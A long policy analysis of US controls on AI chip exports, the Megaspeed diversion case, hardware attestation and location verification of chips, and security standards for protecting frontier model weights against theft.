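"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives a matching conversion, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 36,000. About 330 of them, or between four and five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, reach the threshold.

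A cluster of 760 chips is tiny next to a frontier training cluster, but it is enough to train a large model. By DeepSeek's figures, the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100. At that rate, 760 chips would complete the run in about five months.

An operator can't avoid the threshold just by splitting its chips among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system. Suppose an operator has three sites that each supply 5 million TPP to Chinese companies. If the sites are linked, the total is 15 million and the operator's chip purchases need a license, but if they are separate, each is below the limit. It is less clear what happens when a Chinese developer rents 5 million TPP from each of three unrelated operators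 and connects them itself, since the operators might not know about one another.

The knowledge requirement is generally the weak point of these legal duties. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to look. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. Front companies are as much of a problem under legal duties as under a certificate, since somebody has to trace the owners either way. But under legal duties, failing to trace them can be an offense even for an operator that never applied for a certificate or license.

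The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exception would be hard to police too, because those systems run on chips that can also train a language model. An inspector would have to find out what the customer was running.

Licensing does little to prevent theft because thieves ignore license requirements. The AI Diffusion Rule had created an export classification for model weights that could have restricted where developers placed their weights abroad, but the November rule removed it.

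### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in these countries "higher-than-normal". Officials can now examine buyers in these countries before the chips leave.

However, a shipment needs no license under this part of the rule if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters in the United States or has an American parent. The exemption requires reports, which Stan describes as monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. Neither account of the exemption mentions a security standard or an audit.

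A Malaysian company with excellent guards, full logs and a customer list it is happy to show inspectors might therefore need a license for its data center in Malaysia, while a new Texas company with none of these could run one next door without a license. In effect, the rule gives every American company a certificate without an application or a check. Even the proposed "trusted United States person" status would require a company to meet security and ownership conditions.

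The exemption provides some protection. Monthly reports would give investigators records to trace, and American prosecutors can take action against an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. The exemption also appears to cover only the five-country requirement, so an American operator that rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies could still need a license. But the exemption relies on a company's nationality as good evidence of its honesty, even though a smuggler can hire a lawyer to set up an American parent company.

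### The Megaspeed investigation

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia chips. A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for possible chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

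On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that bars it from buying advanced American chips without a license (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that day. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). That wording doesn't require proof that diversion has happened. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

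Singapore police are still conducting their own investigation into Megaspeed and six people other than its former chief executive. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

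Before November 2026, BIS did not enforce a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Singapore or Malaysia. Supporters of licensing can fairly argue that a license application would have made an official examine Megaspeed before the chips shipped. That review might not have been enough. Seventeen months passed between the visit and the blacklisting, although Nvidia's own ban presumably limited what Megaspeed could buy in the meantime. An operator that misstates who controls it can also mislead a licensing officer as easily as a certifier.

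### What licensing costs

The November rule also quickly disrupted legitimate business. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or canceled in about the first two weeks after the rule came out, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The summary also reports that Nvidia asked its partners to stop sending servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused related lending. Some of the lost business must be with the Chinese customers the rule targets, so the total overstates the harm to everyone else. Delayed orders may also still go ahead once the buyers have licenses.

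The rule gave companies little time to prepare. BIS issued it without first asking for comments, though the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17 to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to such companies. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion might now worry about rentals it had thought were lawful.

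Certification is supposed to reduce these costs. But licensing makes more sense if officials can't reliably tell honest operators from dishonest ones in advance, because any group they exempt will then include some dishonest operators.

### Selling China no advanced chips at all

Some critics think even a license is too generous when the buyer is in China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An exporter had to show that its shipments would not exceed half the computing power it supplied to American customers. It also had to describe how the buyer screened its own customers and list intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China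 and Macau*.

Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the cap would still have allowed China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026. He cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who warned that the conditions would be hard to verify because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". He would prohibit all such sales.

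The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to deny every license to ship chips more powerful than the H200 to China and other countries of concern, with no waivers. For the H200 and similar chips already on the market, BIS would have to notify Congress 30 days in advance, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. This second barrier is weak, since under the arms export law it is borrowed from, members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions in 50 years without ever blocking a sale.

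David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, took the opposite view, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would preserve American leverage, than to push China into developing its own. On this view, strict controls had handed market share to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and deprived American companies of revenue. But Khawam describes Huawei's chips as well behind Nvidia's in both performance and volume, which would make it hard for Chinese factories to fill the gap and weakens the argument. Beijing has also told its companies to hold off on buying American chips and required some to buy domestic ones alongside them, which suggests that it would build up its own industry either way.

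A complete ban would help enforcement, because a customs officer or prosecutor who found a banned chip in China would know that somebody had broken the law without checking the terms of a license. But it would leave Chinese buyers with only smuggled and rented chips, and they would presumably pay more for both. Data center operators in countries such as Malaysia would then be more tempted to divert chips, so the United States would need an even better way to tell which operators to trust.

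## The case for verifying the hardware instead of trusting the operator

Licenses and certificates both depend largely on what an operator tells officials about its chips, customers and security. Some researchers would rather get the evidence from the hardware. Each chip would report its location and what software it is running, in a form its owner can't easily fake, so regulators and AI developers could rely less on the operator's claims.

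IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. Existing hardware can provide fairly good evidence of a chip's location and the software it is running, but almost no evidence of who is using it. The user's identity matters a great deal when the operator rents out its computing power.

### How attestation works

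Attestation is a signed report from a chip or server showing which hardware and software is running. A developer that wanted to run its model in someone else's data center could use it as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip.
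2. As the machine starts up, each piece of software measures the next piece before handing over control. Measuring means calculating a hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if somebody alters even one character of the program. The machine stores the hashes where later software can't rewrite them.
3. A verifier outside the building sends the chip a random number. The chip combines this number with the hashes and signs the result. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't send an old report from a day when the software was clean.
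4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key that decrypts the model weights. Until then, the data center has only an encrypted copy that it can't use.

The operator must never see the decryption key, because it could then decrypt the weights itself. Confidential computing is meant to keep the key hidden. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operating system and administrators can't read. The developer encrypts the key so that only software inside this area can decrypt it, and that software then decrypts the weights there. Nvidia's main data center chips have supported confidential computing since the H100.

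This arrangement would make theft much harder for the operator's own staff. An administrator who copied the weights from a disk, or a hacker who took over the operating system, would get an unreadable file. The developer could rely less on the operator's hiring and background checks.

However, the thief's target also becomes much smaller. Frontier weights are too large to send out quickly, whereas a typical encryption key is 32 bytes and would fit on a piece of paper. The thief would still need the encrypted file, but the defender could no longer rely on the size of the weights to protect the most valuable secret, which is now the key.

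The protection also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, contrasts attestation with secure boot, a simpler feature that makes a device refuse any software its manufacturer hasn't signed. Secure boot needs only the manufacturer's public key, so the device holds no secret for an attacker to extract. With attestation, anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can forge its reports. Researchers have broken hardware security features before, and a manufacturer can't patch a flaw in the silicon of chips it has already sold.

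A genuine attestation report shows that a machine is running the approved program, but a bug in that program could still leak the weights. Ruiloba Portilla also mentions attacks that carry data out through the model's ordinary answers. Attestation at a rented data center doesn't protect the copy of the weights on the developer's own systems.

### Extending the checks to a whole site

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), Onni Aarne of IAPS proposes extending these methods from individual machines to entire data centers. Aarne would combine reports from processors and network equipment with tamper-evident security cameras and verifiable access controls. Outsiders could examine this evidence without learning the weights or all of the code.

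A server might stop reporting for twenty minutes at night. The door log records a technician entering the room, the camera footage shows the technician replacing a power supply, and the server comes back with the same chip key and hashes. An outside checker could reasonably accept that the outage was a repair. If the footage had a gap, or the server came back with a different chip, the developer could withhold the decryption key until someone had inspected the machine.

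Such a system would help most against an attacker who can touch the hardware, a threat that attestation can't stop by itself. Cameras make it harder to open a server unnoticed. But the operator controls the rooms, power and wiring, and a determined operator might show the camera a false scene. Ruiloba Portilla notes that somebody would have to check the cameras on site and that sophisticated attacks could still get around them.

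A certifier can't require this system yet because it doesn't exist as a product. Aarne says the component technologies form a patchwork, and researchers still need to develop some of the protocols and physical security. He adds that a government can't mandate verification without precise standards for what operators must verify. If a certifier wrote "hardware-verified" into its requirements today, each operator would have to decide what the phrase meant.

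*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more ambitious tools proposed for possible international treaties. Devices on the network cables would record a random sample of the data passing between parts of a cluster, and inspectors could compare the sample with what the operator said the cluster was running. The paper also describes sealed servers that would block prohibited work, and random checks on the owners and locations of chips from manufacture to destruction.

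These tools could reveal something about how an operator uses its chips, but they are a long way from routine use. Chips in a cluster exchange enormous amounts of data, some of it encrypted, and nobody has worked out how to make a server fully tamper-proof. The tools are also better suited to a treaty between rival states, where each side expects the other to cheat, than to certifying a company that wants to cooperate. Cameras and door logs are a more realistic place to start because an operator can add them to an existing building.

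### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also prove that it is near a certain place. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared ways of doing this and favored measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. This is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and GPS works poorly inside data centers, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

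The method needs a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, since cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and signing takes time. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum possible distance.

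An operator might claim that a chip is in Singapore, which is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and about 2,600 km from Shenzhen.

| Round trip to a server in Singapore | Maximum distance | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, but it could be across the border in Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | The chip isn't in mainland China or on Hainan, but it could be in Jakarta or southern Thailand |
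| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Singapore or in Shenzhen |

Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at up to 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator could use that speed, which would put the 10-millisecond limit at 1,500 km and still rule out Hainan.

Because the answer must be signed with the chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore can't answer for a chip in Shenzhen without forwarding the random number to it and waiting at least 26 milliseconds for the signed answer. If a smuggler has copied the key onto the Singapore computer, however, that computer can sign the answer immediately, and the check won't detect that the chip is in Shenzhen.

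A slow answer is much less informative than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows. Congestion can also delay an answer from a chip that hasn't been smuggled, so a regulator can't treat a slow answer as proof of smuggling.

Several landmark servers can narrow down the chip's location, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Internet routes vary, so *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using past measurements to estimate which location best fits all the delays. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports tests in which measurements from 167 landmark servers placed an older Nvidia V100 chip within 270 km of its declared site and ruled out all 11 decoys. The tests also located a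 newer B200 to within 44 km. Results were better where landmark servers were closer together.

This precision is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but the method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. The method also can't show that a chip is still in its approved building. An operator with a certificate for one secure site could move chips to an insecure warehouse across town and still pass the check, because the response time would be almost the same.

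Much of the technology is ready. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a rudimentary version has worked on H100 chips, and manufacturers could enable secure, automated checks through a firmware update, without new hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips in its data centers.

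### CSET's comparison of location methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, is the most detailed comparison of the options. It covers five groups of methods: site visits by inspectors, inspections of chips that owners mail in, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and the delay method, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

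Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose any method that meets the criteria.

The researchers then compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. This makes sense because an inspector has to travel to every site, while an existing network of landmark servers can check another chip for almost nothing. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million, about the price of 33 chips at $30,000 each.

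Trying so many scenarios makes the ranking less dependent on any one guess about costs. But a simulation can't show how many smugglers would defeat the checks in practice, and no one appears to have published a trial on many chips whose owners were trying to cheat. Feldgoise says that ping checks have "serious limitations" and that inspections would still be useful for following up on suspicious results. He expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

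CSET also examined how a chip should sign its answers. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical article from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, reports that CSET found signing in ordinary software to be the cheapest but least secure option. Signing in dedicated hardware was the most secure, but it couldn't cover chips that customers already had. CSET recommended firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, as a compromise. Some chips under export controls lack a trusted execution environment, so firmware signing wouldn't cover them. The network would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers.

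### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

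The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the text quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and using techniques feasible on the day the act became law. This makes a firmware update much more likely than a redesigned chip.

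The Chip Security Act might not require location signals, although people often describe it as a chip-tracking bill. The Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also included an option that would return the United States to trusting the operator. An American company could periodically certify that it could account for all the chips, provided the Commerce Department had first determined that the company had secure and continuous control of them.

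The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, but the H100 prototype makes his account easier to believe.

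In November 2026, negotiators were considering adding the bill and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense bill. Rehman expected the final text in December, and negotiators do not appear to have announced an outcome by the start of that month.

Nvidia has begun to require some checks itself. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, far fewer than smugglers are thought to have brought into China in 2024 and 2025. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets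 Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment, so it evidently doesn't think the software is enough. Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover American operators, and neither does the November export rule for five countries. Chips can also be diverted from an American company's foreign data center, and the check would be only a small burden on that company.

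### Attackers, missing chips and unknown tenants

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead of a stored key. The method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests better physical protection for the key, which would make location checks much more trustworthy. That would help future chips more than those already in use.

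Smugglers can more easily exploit hardware that nobody has enrolled. A chip can't respond to a location check if its firmware lacks the feature or its owner disconnects it. IAPS therefore recommends combining location checks with a central registry of chips, so that regulators know which ones should respond.

Even with a registry, it would be hard to tell why a chip didn't respond. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips and 2 percent are broken or offline in an average week. Its operator could sell 100 chips and hide the loss among the 400 that normally don't respond. But an inspector could ask to see those 400 chips instead of counting all 20,000.

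In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress makes a similar argument for location checks. Burga says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export, so even an imperfect warning is valuable. Smuggling also becomes slower and riskier if a smuggler has to open thousands of servers and extract a key from each chip, rather than just put the servers on a truck.

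R Street objects that the checks could weaken security. They would add a network connection to a part of the chip meant to keep outsiders out, and attackers could target the landmark servers. This is a real concern for sites with frontier weights, because those sites should have as few outside connections as possible.

The operator could reduce the risk with a gateway that lets out only short answers of a fixed length. If 20,000 chips each sent one 100-byte answer an hour, an attacker who hijacked all of them could extract 48 megabytes a day. At that rate, extracting a terabyte would take about 57 years. But a 32-byte decryption key would fit in a single answer, so the chip would have to prevent the software that answers location checks from reading that key.

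Critics also worry about surveillance and remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more private design in which the chip measures its own distance from a landmark server and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

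None of this reveals who is renting the chips. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that a chip's location doesn't show who controls or uses it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, consider remote cloud access the easiest way around chip controls. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia through a front company can use them all year while every chip passes its location check.

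Confidential computing can make this problem worse. The protected area that stops an operator from stealing a developer's weights also hides other customers' work from the operator, so a barred company would get the same privacy as an honest one. In principle, attestation could let a customer prove a limited fact about its work, such as which approved program it was running, without revealing the rest. But a customer training its own model writes its own code, so a list of approved programs would be of little use unless someone had examined that code.

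### What the certificate would still have to cover

CSIS asks whether technical controls built into chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. They can do so only in part. Hardware checks make a certificate easier to verify, but somebody still has to approve the software, run the landmark servers, investigate chips that don't respond and decide what happens to an operator that fails.

BIS has already tried to combine the two approaches. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, it made national VEU status conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that its chips had stayed in the intended country, and named delay measurements as one possible way to do this. That version of the VEU program probably ended with the Diffusion Rule, but BIS could attach the same condition to the October 2024 version.

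At the American company's proposed site in Bahrain, daily location checks would usefully supplement the inventory that the company would normally send BIS every six months, because they could expose a missing batch of chips much sooner. If the chips answered a landmark server in Bahrain within 10 milliseconds, that could rule out their being in China. Ruling out Iran, which is only some 200 km away across the Gulf, would require answers within about two milliseconds.

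With attestation, a developer that wanted to put its weights in a data center could withhold the decryption key from any machine that failed the check, without waiting for a certifier to act. The certifier could then spend less time on the operator's software settings and more on whether anyone could tamper with the servers. At RAND's highest security level, hardware protection would be only one part of the defense.

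For customers, BIS would still depend on the company's list and on somebody willing to trace the owners of the firms on it.

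## Is there a security standard good enough to certify against?

Even with attestation and location checks, a certifier would need a list of everything else a secure site must have. The list has to be demanding enough to stop the attackers who matter, and precise enough that two inspectors would reach the same verdict on the same site. Existing standards come fairly close to meeting these requirements for defense against ordinary criminals, but the most detailed list for defense against the best foreign intelligence services is a partial draft from March 2026.

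### The five security levels

Most people who discuss the security of model weights use a scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. The methods include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, and sending soldiers to seize the building. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 methods against real targets.

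The researchers also defined five grades of attacker. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each grade was to succeed with each route in a single operation against a company with basic defenses. The researchers generally assigned a defense to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes seemed feasible only for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

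Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, central management of encryption keys, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
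| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to weights, software that makes copying them harder, an insider threat program, constant penetration testing, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, the best of which can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
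| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for copies that serve customers, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

The layers matter because any one of them may fail. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers let through one attempt in 4, four let through one in 16, and eight let through one in 256. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off six of the eight, an attacker may have only two to get through.

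RAND also warns that extra spending on defenses against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A certifier should therefore require a site to pass in every category, rather than add up points and let excellent firewalls offset poor staff vetting.

The levels mostly assume that a foreign state is trying to take the weights in secret. Protecting the weights is much harder if the host government is willing to use its legal powers or police against the company. The same guards and locks could therefore deserve a lower rating in one country than in another. For a site like the one the American company wants to open in Bahrain, the certifier would have to judge the host government as well as the building.

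The researchers did not intend anyone to certify against the levels as written. They describe their lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and the experts they consulted disagreed more at each higher level. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed only modestly over SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A certifier would therefore have the least expert agreement to rely on when judging defenses against the attackers that governments worry about most.

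### What ordinary certificates cover

An operator that applied for trusted status would probably start by presenting the certificates it already has. Three are especially common:

- In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls meet general criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for matters such as confidentiality.
- An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing its information security risks. The company decides which controls those risks call for and has to justify leaving others out.
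- FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud services, is more prescriptive. Its High baseline contains about 400 controls from SP 800-53, a catalog of security measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

These certificates cover passwords, software updates, visitor logs, backups and incident response, which make up much of SL1 and SL2. FedRAMP High goes further, and RAND includes compliance with it among the measures for SL4. But it is only one of dozens of measures, so a cloud service with FedRAMP High authorization may still fall far short of SL4.

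The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and SP 800-53, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner. Its main finding is that the standards work well in the environments they were designed for, but none was designed for AI training. FedRAMP takes its controls from SP 800-53, so it presumably has many of the same gaps.

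One gap is in monitoring internal traffic. A conventional data center inspects traffic as it enters and leaves, but in a training cluster most traffic passes between chips inside the building, too fast for ordinary equipment to inspect. An intruder who is already inside may therefore go unnoticed.

Another gap is the management network. Each server contains a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server, reinstall its software or change its settings. An attacker who takes over the system that controls these small computers could reach the whole cluster. The foundation recommends giving this network the highest level of protection, isolating it from everything else and vetting the suppliers of its firmware.

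Checkpoints are a third problem. A training run can last for months, so the developer regularly saves the state of the model in case something breaks. Each checkpoint is a copy of the model that a thief could take, and an auditor who checks only the finished model will miss these copies. The foundation found that existing standards don't adequately cover who can read or alter checkpoints. Those standards also rarely call for sufficient protection against spies who pick up electromagnetic signals leaking from equipment, except at classified sites.

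NIST has begun to fill these gaps. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, compares AI data centers with the supercomputers for which NIST has already written security guidance. It divides a site into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and identifies threats and possible solutions. But the draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related project, so following it in full would not prevent an operator from hiring a spy.

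The draft is meant to prepare for later guidelines, and was open for public comment until September 25, 2026. Private companies don't have to follow it, but Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators expect.

None of these standards would do much about diversion. A SOC 2 auditor doesn't normally investigate whether a customer has a hidden Chinese parent company, and a site could meet every SL4 requirement while renting chips to a front company. A certificate meant to prevent both weight theft and diversion would need separate rules on customers and chip inventories, which the export regulations already partly supply.

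### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades.

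The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a set of additions to the existing catalog. Many entries in the catalog have blanks for an organization to fill in. One requires two people to approve certain actions, but lets the organization choose which. The overlay directs operators to focus on actions that involve the weights or their encryption keys, and requires one of the two approvers of an operation on the weights to hold the highest clearance. An operator that already follows SP 800-53 can easily see what it would have to add.

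The draft covers ten of the catalog's 20 families of controls:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- program management
- personnel security
- system and services acquisition
- supply chain risk management
- system and communications protection
- system and information integrity

Within those families, version 0.1 includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and setting up staff vetting. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A site that met all its requirements would still need most of the ordinary measures from other high-security standards to reach SL5.

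The design places one protected network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet. Staff use it in shielded rooms that follow US government rules for handling sensitive intelligence. The rooms have no wireless devices, and their double-door entrances admit only authorized people. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. The weights are kept in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Each enclave must fit within one facility and can run only code that the organization has tested and signed. Traffic between sites on the outer network passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

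Several parts of the plan depend on governments. A private company can interview job applicants and their references, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to expose a trained spy. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely companies can monitor their staff. Only the government and its contractors have access to the strongest network encryption devices and to a program for buying chips from trusted factories. It is also unclear whether suitable AI chips will be ready in time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor to protect their memory, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks.

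The draft would also be hard to certify against because it leaves important numbers open. It requires a limit on the data leaving an enclave but doesn't set that limit. It also requires tests of whether someone could smuggle data out, but lets the organization decide how often to run them, so an operator could comply by testing every month or every five years. The draft also makes the company's own security chief responsible for approving its facilities, although it lists the value of this self-certification as an open question.

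SL5's isolation rules would also block location checks, because a chip with no outside connection can't answer a landmark server. A certifier that wanted both would have to make an exception for SL5 sites, perhaps by having inspectors count the chips in person.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The limit on outgoing data is probably the most useful idea in the draft, because it works even if nobody notices the theft. The time a thief needs is:

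time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Before taking the file, a thief can round each parameter to 4 bits, which cuts the size to 0.5 TB but makes the model somewhat worse.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 TB | Time to copy 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
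| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes (0.8 megabits) per second | 231 days | 58 days |

If data could leave at only 100 kilobytes per second, copying the weights would take 231 days. The security team would have months to notice, and the model might be out of date by the time the copy was complete. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief could finish before the team had met to discuss the alarm. The limit has to apply to all exits combined, because ten connections at 100 kilobytes per second each would cut the time to 23 days.

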